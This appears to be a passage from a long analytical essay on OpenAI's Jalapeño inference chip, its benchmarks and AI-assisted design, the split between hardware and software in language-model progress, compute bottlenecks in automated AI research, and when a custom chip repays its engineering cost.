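On a GPU, data pass through a complicated system of shared memories on their way to the cores. The GPU hides the delays by having plenty of other work ready, so it runs small jobs inefficiently. Jalapeño has 64 groups of cores, and each group has a direct path to its own share of the main memory, about 3.4 of the chip's 216 gigabytes. Programmers choose where to put the weights and the KV cache so that each group mostly reads from its own share. One network combines the groups' partial results, and another carries all other traffic.

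The cores use a systolic array, as the TPU does. Shan and colleagues point out that it handles small tables more efficiently than the larger arrays in TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Etched's chips.

The design makes programming harder because the hardware fetches data before the cores request them, and the cores have to wait when its predictions are wrong. Software-controlled transfers would be more predictable, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI works around the problem by having Codex, its programming agent, search for versions of each kernel that fetch data at the right time.

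OpenAI also decided to run both phases on the same chips. Operators of Nvidia and AMD systems often divide their GPUs into one pool for prefill and one for decode, which can make each pool more efficient. But if an operator splits 100 chips evenly and prefill grows to 70% of the work, the 50 prefill chips limit the system to 71% of the load it could handle if all 100 chips ran both phases (50/0.7), and 29 of the decode chips sit idle.

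OpenAI had good reason to expect such shifts. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, after it started hiring the chip team. Reasoning models write many more tokens per request because they think at length. Agents later changed the workload again because they repeatedly process long histories of their own work. A chip sized for the chatbots of mid-2024 would not have suited reasoning models or agents very well.

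### The tests against Blackwell

In June Tan had said that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's TPUs in speed and efficiency, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) followed in August with measurements on three models that anyone can download. OpenAI used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, with requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The Nvidia figures are for the GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B and for the newer GB300 on the other two models. Each cell gives Jalapeño's result first and Blackwell's second:

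| Model | Peak tokens/s per kilowatt, input and output | Shortest time for a whole request | Fastest writing for one user, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

Jalapeño therefore did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak and responded 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Shan and colleagues confirmed that models running on it scored about as well on school mathematics problems as they do when running on Nvidia's chips, so the speed caused no obvious loss of quality.

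OpenAI calculated work per watt from the chips' official power ratings, which are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying work per watt by these ratings gives about 16,500 tokens per second for a GB300 running DeepSeek R1 and about 13,700 for a Jalapeño. Nvidia's chip therefore did 20% more work, but its power rating is twice as high. OpenAI cares most about work per watt because, according to Shan and colleagues, it is short of electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space.

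The ratings also leave out the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues estimate that 128 Jalapeño chips and their host computers draw roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. When they compared total system power, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every setting.

OpenAI reports a much larger advantage at 169 tokens per second per user, where Jalapeño processed 104 times as much DeepSeek R1 work per kilowatt as the GB300. But that was the fastest the GB300 ran for any user, and a GPU reaches that speed only when it serves very few users at once. The ratio matters for a service that needs answers this fast, but much less for one whose users can wait a little longer.

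### Why Rubin is the fairer comparison

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use HBM4, the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño, and reached tape-out only a month before it. Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. SemiAnalysis had found, based on Nvidia's published results, that a Rubin system did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system, which uses Blackwell chips. A chip could therefore beat Blackwell comfortably and still be behind the best hardware on sale.

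Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in Nvidia's July results, and almost the same number per dollar. Only the Rubin results included speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of 3 to 5, so Jalapeño could become considerably cheaper than Rubin. Some of that advantage would come from Broadcom's profit margins, which are lower than Nvidia's, rather than from a better design.

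OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of tests. Each request was a single question with a single answer, which is fairly easy to serve. Agents hold long, multi-step conversations that make the KV cache harder to manage, and OpenAI had no results for SemiAnalysis's benchmark of such work. Rubin's software was also at an early stage, so both chips will probably get faster.

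### What OpenAI left open

Two of the three models in the tests came from other companies, and none was part of OpenAI's original production plan for the chip. DeepSeek R1 compresses its keys and values, and OpenAI had no kernels for this on Jalapeño until it prepared for the benchmark. A team using Codex brought all three models to high performance within two months. The engineers also got the chip to run the 1993 video game *Doom* at 36 frames per second. Jalapeño's advantage is even larger on OpenAI's own most advanced models, according to the company, but it has not published those measurements.

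Each new family of models still needs tuning and new kernels, some of which are about 3,000 lines long. Programmers can write new code in weeks, so this penalty is much smaller than the one in Etched's original plan.

OpenAI did make some bets in designing the hardware. Jalapeño's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, a quarter of its 4-bit peak. If future models needed 8-bit precision throughout, prefill could take up to four times as long. OpenAI also fixed the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed, which suits some mixtures of prefill and decode better than others.

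OpenAI did pay for some flexibility it may never need. A network can connect up to 2,048 of the chips, which Shan and colleagues estimate is enough for models with 10 to 20 trillion weights. They put this networking at only about 10% of the system's cost, so OpenAI can prepare for much larger models without designing the whole chip around them.

### How AI helped to design the circuits

OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025 and described the work in November 2026. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the main results. The model made one multiplier about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates that AI's changes reduced the area of the standard circuit elements by about 10% in the matrix units and 13% in the vector units, which handle most of the other arithmetic. If circuits are 10% smaller, designers can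 fit about 11% more of them into the same space.

It is harder to tell how much time AI saved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how much its models shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. But *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which Brockman gave a more modest account. He said that engineers first optimised the components themselves, and the model's search for better versions then took weeks off the schedule.

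If AI saved only weeks, most of the speed had other causes. OpenAI also credits Broadcom, which has long experience of turning other companies' designs into working chips, and close cooperation between its own hardware and software engineers. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has cautioned that an AI agent can't design hardware in the simple loop of writing, compiling and testing that works for software.

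AI can also speed up the design of general-purpose processors. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's models rewrote code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, improving their power use, speed and area by up to 14%. The work took under five months, and OpenAI says such progress would normally take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing.

Nvidia uses AI to design circuits, verify them and test layouts. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that its chief scientist, Bill Dally, dreams of asking a model for a new GPU and going skiing for a couple of days while the model designs it. If GPU makers also bring out better chips sooner, a team with a custom chip can't count on a lasting lead. The Lisp machine companies lost theirs to ordinary processors.

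### How AI helped to program the chip

AI's contribution to the software may matter more. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts. The gain for the whole model is smaller. For example, if those parts took up half the running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the model 1.29 times as fast.

The programmers could start before the chip existed because OpenAI had a simulator that predicted its speed to within 5%. After the chips arrived, software changes more than doubled output in some settings in under two weeks. Engineers guided the early kernel work closely, but Codex later wrote the DeepSeek kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

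New chips, such as Graphcore's, have usually lacked good software. If an AI agent can write fast kernels for an unfamiliar chip in weeks, a new chip no longer needs thousands of outside programmers to become useful. That would also weaken the hardware lottery, since researchers could test an unusual AI design on unusual hardware without first spending months on kernels. But TechInsights considers Jalapeño's immature software a weak point, and most small teams don't have OpenAI's models, engineers and computing power.

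### Does faster chip design make it safer to order early?

A shorter design cycle makes it less risky to order a chip early, because AI designs have less time to change before the chip arrives. But it also makes waiting less of a disadvantage, since a software-first team can get its chip sooner after its prototype works. Faster chip design therefore doesn't clearly favour either strategy.

The effect on the whole schedule is also fairly small so far. If AI really did cut the design stage from 18 months to nine, OpenAI will still have taken about 42 months from its first hiring to large-scale production at the end of 2027. Without AI it would have taken about 51 months, so the saving is about 18%.

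OpenAI is an example of the software-first strategy. It had language models working on other companies' hardware before it started on the chip, and those models then helped design and program it. A hardware-first team in the 1980s or 1990s had no such help. A hardware-first team today could use the same tools, but no agent can tune a chip for an AI design that nobody has found yet.

### Why OpenAI still buys GPUs

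Jalapeño is only for inference. Tom's Hardware notes that its 4-bit number format may not be precise enough for training, and OpenAI will keep using accelerators from Nvidia and other companies for both training and inference. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman and others linked with AGI, before Jalapeño's deployment was due to start. The custom chip may make such models cheaper to run, but OpenAI did not need it to develop them.

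OpenAI also plans to use large numbers of chips from AMD and Nvidia. AMD expects OpenAI to start bringing AMD's Helios systems online in the second half of 2026, as the first part of a 6-gigawatt deployment. TechInsights estimates that OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia could be worth up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. The next target for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, according to Shan and colleagues, which would power about 80,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. That is a sixtieth of the AMD deployment, though OpenAI and Broadcom plan to reach gigawatts eventually.

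Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that OpenAI uses several suppliers because different chips are best for different work and the ranking keeps changing. Having several suppliers also helps OpenAI negotiate prices. The company has no plans to sell Jalapeño to others, because Ho expects OpenAI to need every chip it can get.

### Chips at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

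Several other AI developers design chips, with very different results. Amazon's Trainium is well established, and Shan and colleagues mention it alongside Google's TPU. The same analysts say Microsoft's and Meta's programmes have made little progress, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. Both companies run AI services on a very large scale, so knowing the workload and having the money are evidently not enough to produce a competitive chip quickly.

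Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the least far along of the four companies. It confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to start designing chips in-house, long after Claude had become widely used running on other companies' hardware.

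## Language models: how much progress came from software and how much from hardware

A custom chip such as Jalapeño makes a finished language model cheaper to run. The models themselves improved because developers used far more computation to train them and also learned to get more out of each operation. Researchers combine the two in one quantity, *effective compute*:

effective compute = computation performed × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

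Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a developer uses five times as much computation as a year earlier, and its new software could match the old results with a third of the computation:

- Year 0: 10 units × 1 = 10 units of effective compute
- Year 1: 50 units × 3 = 150 units of effective compute

The new model should then be about as good as one built with the old software and 150 units of computation. "Software" here includes better training data as well as better AI designs, because most estimates can't separate the two.

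### Estimating efficiency from a loss curve

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition network as accurate as AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated a halving time of nine months, with a range from under four months to 25 months.

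For language models, researchers often measure performance by the *loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. As developers add weights and training text, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find E and the other constants by fitting the curve to the results of real models.

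In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better software made each weight and each token more useful at constant yearly rates, and found the rates that best matched the published results. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If a weight became 1.5 times as useful in a year and a token twice as useful, the same amount of computation would be three times as effective.

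"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7 times a year, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.8 to 6.3. Over the period studied, software made training about 22,000 times as efficient, while the computation that developers performed grew about 10 million-fold. Software accounted for roughly 38% of the doublings in effective compute, which is the product of these two gains.

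The method assumes that all developers had equally good software at any one time. Ho, who works at the research group Epoch AI, now calls this assumption clearly false. In the group's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he cites the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newer estimates differ even more, partly because they compare different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analyses a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. All contestants train on the same text, so better data can't help them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

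*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of losses. It fits a curve to many models and, as a check, looks for newer models that match older ones with less computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach each score.

| What the estimate compares | Gain per year | Range |
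|---|---|---|
| Small models with the same training text | 1.6× | not given |
| Prices of running open models | 3× | not given |
| Benchmark scores, fitted curve | 6× | 2–50× |
| Newer models that match older ones | 10× | 2–400× |
| Cheapest model to reach each score | 60× | not given |

Comparing just two models can give an absurd estimate of software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, software would become 244 million times as efficient in a year (5¹²).

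The highest figures also reflect how little computation a developer needs to catch up. One way is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the computation. But distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained. A team that wants to build the first human-level AI has no better model to copy, so it can't count on gains of 60 times a year.

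*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources put the halving time between six and eight months, which is a roughly 3- to 4-fold gain per year. One of the three is an explicit guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho guesses 10-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Threefold per year is a cautious working figure, and the real rate could easily be higher.

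### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better chips account for only part of this. Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into three factors:

- Each chip did 1.41 times as many operations per second every year.
- Developers used 1.69 times as many chips.
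- Training runs lasted 1.53 times as long.

In doublings, better chips contributed about a quarter of the growth, longer runs a third, and more chips the remaining two-fifths.

Training runs have recently grown 1.4-fold longer each year, but they can't keep growing at this rate. A developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later, with newer chips and better software. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training computation would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

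Developers can make up the difference by spending more on chips. Each year, AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, while the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

The split between software and hardware depends on which software estimate is right. The following shares assume that training computation grows 5-fold a year and chips get 1.41 times as fast:

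| Software gain per year | Share from software | Share from faster chips | Share from more chips and longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 23% | 17% | 61% |
| 3× | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| 10× | 59% | 9% | 32% |

Faster chips account for the smallest share in every row. They matter somewhat more than this share suggests, because a better chip at the same price also frees money for more chips. But most of the growth in physical computation came from larger budgets.

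For a small model, the balance can look quite different. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL cost an estimated $43,000–50,000 to train in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to needing fewer operations, because the training text was better and repeated less. The remaining factor of a little over 2 probably came from keeping the chips busier. Cheaper hardware therefore contributed slightly more than all the software gains together, though Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

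### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer way of encoding word order, and measured how much more computation the older version needed to reach the same loss.

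Most of the improvements each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even after adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better training text and better ways of splitting text into tokens, Gundlach and colleagues reached only about 76, which was still too small by a factor of 290.

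Researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

An advantage that grows with computation can produce large gains without any new ideas. Suppose a new AI design is 5 times as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles each time developers use 10 times as much computation. With a million times as much computation, the new design is 320 times as efficient as the old one (5 × 2⁶).

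Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023. At that size they estimate the following gains since 2012:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers saves a factor of 352.
- Dividing the computation better between weights and text saves a factor of 3.7. Developers had followed a 2020 recipe that favoured very large models with too little text, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022.
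- All the other changes they examined save a factor of 2.6.

The product is about 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000. Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of it, and both save more as training runs grow. So part of the software progress that earlier studies measured came from using more hardware.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a developer keeps enlarging a mixture-of-experts transformer, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year. But its efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so measured against that baseline, the rate of progress is zero.

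The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve about 100,000-fold. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data or in the training that teaches models to reason. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Scale-dependent gains are probably real, but they may not be the main reason for recent progress.

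### What a small machine can show

If much of a design's advantage appears only at large scale, a team can't perfect its software on modest machines. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the software gain over a decade was only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, while chips that double in speed every two years gain 32-fold in the same time. A team that ran only experiments of that size would have concluded that software was progressing more slowly than hardware.

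Small experiments can make a method look better or worse than it would be at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work well in small models and fail in large ones. Other methods are useful only once a model is capable enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. Some designs could also be worse than the standard one at small scale but better at large scale.

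But a team with a small machine can do more than test whether one prototype works. It can train models of increasing size and compare how steeply the loss falls for different designs. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between LSTMs and transformers this way, using models with at most 29 million weights. A steeper curve is a good reason to try a larger experiment, though only that experiment can confirm that the curve continues.

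The software-first strategy can still work despite this problem, because it only requires hardware that is commercially available, even if it is expensive. When researchers needed larger transformers, they bought or rented more GPUs. But this doesn't justify relying on a single PC, as Peter Voss did in 2002.

### Can more researchers replace computing power?

Better software might still come mainly from clever people, with experiments as a minor expense. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily an AI company can replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse. If the elasticity is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, the company raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by 2%.

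The elasticity also determines how much a company gains from extra researchers when its computing power stays the same. If both inputs count equally at the start, the standard formula gives these increases in research output:

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
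| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and computing power limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. At 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work accelerated.

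Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing researchers' work could keep improving AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

The two methods gave opposite answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, one method suggests an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes.

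However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those have become more expensive. The largest training runs grow 5-fold a year and performance per dollar only 1.49-fold, so a full-sized experiment costs about 3.4 times as much each year. The companies kept paying for larger experiments instead of replacing them with staff. When Whitfill and Wu took this into account, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

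The data can't settle the matter, because there are only 27 observations and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

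Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that computing power and researchers can substitute for each other more easily in AI than in most industries, so a shortage of chips may not slow progress until late. Even with an elasticity of substitution below 1, a lot of progress can come before that slowdown. In the paper's worked example, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.83 in the table, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

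*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around the shortage. For instance, researchers could learn to predict large-scale results from smaller experiments, or use more efficient software so that each experiment needs less computing power. More efficient software would help most if researchers kept studying models of the same ability. If they always moved on to the largest model they could train, the models' growing size would use up the savings.

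Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper calculates that AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or training computation only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. It estimates the actual figure at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and suggests that it has been rising. On these rough numbers, continued acceleration still depends on more hardware.

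A direct test would be more informative than further estimates from company budgets, and Whitfill and Ho call for one in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For example, a company could give some of its researchers much less computing power than others and compare how much each group achieves.

### How efficiently AI uses experiments

Researchers can also save computing power by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems do this on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every system, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the tasks and the coding agent to 24 human experts, and compared the AI systems with the best human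 attempt at each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 23 hours of GPU time to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically need 10. If chips get 1.41 times as fast each year, they take almost two and a half years to offer the same saving. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

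The quality of the final results, regardless of the computation used, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions, none of which contained a component new to the literature. The best systems mostly tuned and combined known methods. Such tuning and combining can save a lot of computing power once researchers have a promising AI design, but the design itself may have to come from elsewhere. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, though.

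The tasks also give quick, reliable scores, unlike much research at AI companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. A benchmark run on one GPU also can't show whether an AI system would recognise an idea that only works on thousands of GPUs.

AI systems could save even more if they could predict the results of experiments without running them. Given a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, the best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. So AI systems still need to run most experiments whose results matter.

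### The software-limited singularity

Researchers debated whether hardware or software was holding AI back long before language models. A common argument before 2010 was that computers would match the brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software would follow within about two more, which implied human-level AI before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. In a summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg objected that a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not produced a comparable gain in intelligence. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was what limited progress.

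Shulman and Sandberg mainly argued that whether hardware or software is the bottleneck affects what happens after human-level AI arrives. If hardware is the limit, the first such system will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so they will be able to run only a few copies and progress will be fairly gradual. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right program, creating a hardware overhang like the one chess programmers had in the 1990s. The builders could then run many fast copies at once, and progress could be sudden.

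Language models don't fit either case entirely. Developers have used close to as much computing power as they could afford for their largest training runs, which suggests that hardware is the limit. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and one copy runs on eight, the same chips can run 12,500 copies as soon as training ends. So there can be an overhang for running a model even when there was none for training it.

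Sandberg also argued that 10,000 people probably can't achieve in one year what 1,000 achieve in ten, because researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell describes a similar limit for millions of AI researchers, who would have to divide up their work and recombine the results. If waiting for experiments is the problem, faster chips help more than additional ones.

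### How much computing power a brain needs

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* said it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware was as powerful as a brain. One way to estimate the necessary power is to count the brain's signals, or spikes. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each receives about one spike per second, and simulating a spike takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

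In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the computation needed to imitate the retina. In a 2020 review, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, but he considered a very wide range possible.

A single H100 GPU does roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so by Carlsmith's figure it already matches a brain's computing power. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Brain-level hardware is evidently not enough for human-level AI, and the estimates are little help in working out how much computation it takes to find the software.

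They are also a poor guide to training. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. Developers have trained language models with well over 10 times as many. Either today's software learns less from each operation than a brain does, or the brain does more computation than Carlsmith estimated.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra based an influential 2020 forecast on estimates of the brain's computing power, together with projections of hardware prices, spending and software efficiency. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra underestimated software progress. An error in the estimated rate of software progress can therefore matter as much as an error in the brain estimate.

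### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that could use more and more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually did better. Sutton attributed their success to the falling cost of computation.

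Sutton advises researchers to prefer general methods that keep improving as computing power grows. This is advice about choosing an AI design, though it may sound like an argument for building hardware first. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support his advice, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. They are not an independent test, however. Gundlach acknowledges that the team chose historically important improvements, which tend to scale well.

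Training data is a partial exception to Sutton's lesson. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the measured software progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. They use some of that money to pay people to write examples and design exercises for skills the models lack. Human knowledge is still valuable in this form, though programmers no longer write it into the AI design as rules.

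Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" also relies on computation becoming cheaper for everyone, which happened largely because chip makers sold general-purpose processors and GPUs in huge numbers. A team that orders a chip for one AI design gets cheaper computation only for that design, so it benefits in the way Sutton describes only if it has already picked a design that keeps improving with scale.

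## When a custom chip pays: cost, waiting and the risk that AI designs change

A company that already runs a popular model can work out from five numbers whether a custom chip would repay its cost:

- C is what the company spends on computing each year.
- a is the share of that spending the chip could take over.
- g is how many times as much work the chip does per dollar as the hardware it replaces, counting the price of each chip and its electricity.
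- L is the number of years the chip stays in use.
- F is the one-time engineering cost.

Work that used to cost a dollar costs 1/g dollars on the chip, which saves 1 − 1/g. The chip pays for itself if

a × C × (1 − 1/g) × L > F

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly $500 million, according to industry sources cited in The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026). Suppose such a chip is twice as cost-efficient as a GPU (g = 2) and can handle 60% of the company's computing (a = 0.6). It then saves 30 cents of every dollar in the computing budget, so the company needs a budget of $1.67 billion over the chip's life to recover the $500 million. That is $556 million a year if the chip lasts three years, or $1.67 billion if it lasts one.

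A much better chip lowers the break-even spending less than one might expect. With g = 10 and a three-year life, the company still has to spend $309 million a year on computation, and even a chip that did its work for free would require $278 million. Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues proposed a "two-for-two" rule in *ASIC Clouds* (2016), under which a chip at least breaks even if the computation costs more than twice F and the chip is more than twice as cost-efficient. The formula gives the same answer when the chip takes over all the work, because halving a cost of 2F saves F.

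The largest AI companies easily meet this threshold. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. If a custom chip replaced the hardware behind 60% of that spending and was only 10% more cost-efficient, it would save about $2.2 billion a year. A participant in Semiconductor Engineering's *Bespoke Silicon Redefines Custom ASICs* says that 1% of Google's costs would pay for many chip teams. A research group that spends $20 million a year on computing would need 83 years to recover $500 million, even with the chip that is twice as cost-efficient.

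### What the one-time cost has been

F was once far smaller. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, estimated it for several kinds of data-centre chip, including one for neural networks, on manufacturing processes from 250 to 16 nanometres. A set of masks cost about $65,000 on the oldest process and $5.7 million on the newest. For the neural-network chip, their figures imply the following totals for work that would have cost $100 million on GPUs:

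| Process | One-time cost | Work per dollar, compared with a GPU | Total cost with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 175× | $3.8 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 397× | $4.6 million |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 989× | $8.7 million |

Chips made with any of these three processes make the computation itself almost free, so the oldest process is the cheapest choice until the same work would cost $326 million on GPUs. Khazraee and colleagues add that a team with low one-time costs can replace its chips more often as the software changes.

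The advice depends on the large gains in the third column, which come from modelling the chips and comparing them with a GPU that had no matrix instructions. Google's first TPU, also a 28-nanometre chip, did only 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server. Today a custom chip might be just twice as good as a GPU made on the same process. In the table, going from 16 back to 28 nanometres reduces the gain by a factor of 2.5, and a similar loss would leave that chip worse than the GPU. An AI chip that has to compete with current GPUs therefore usually needs an expensive modern process.

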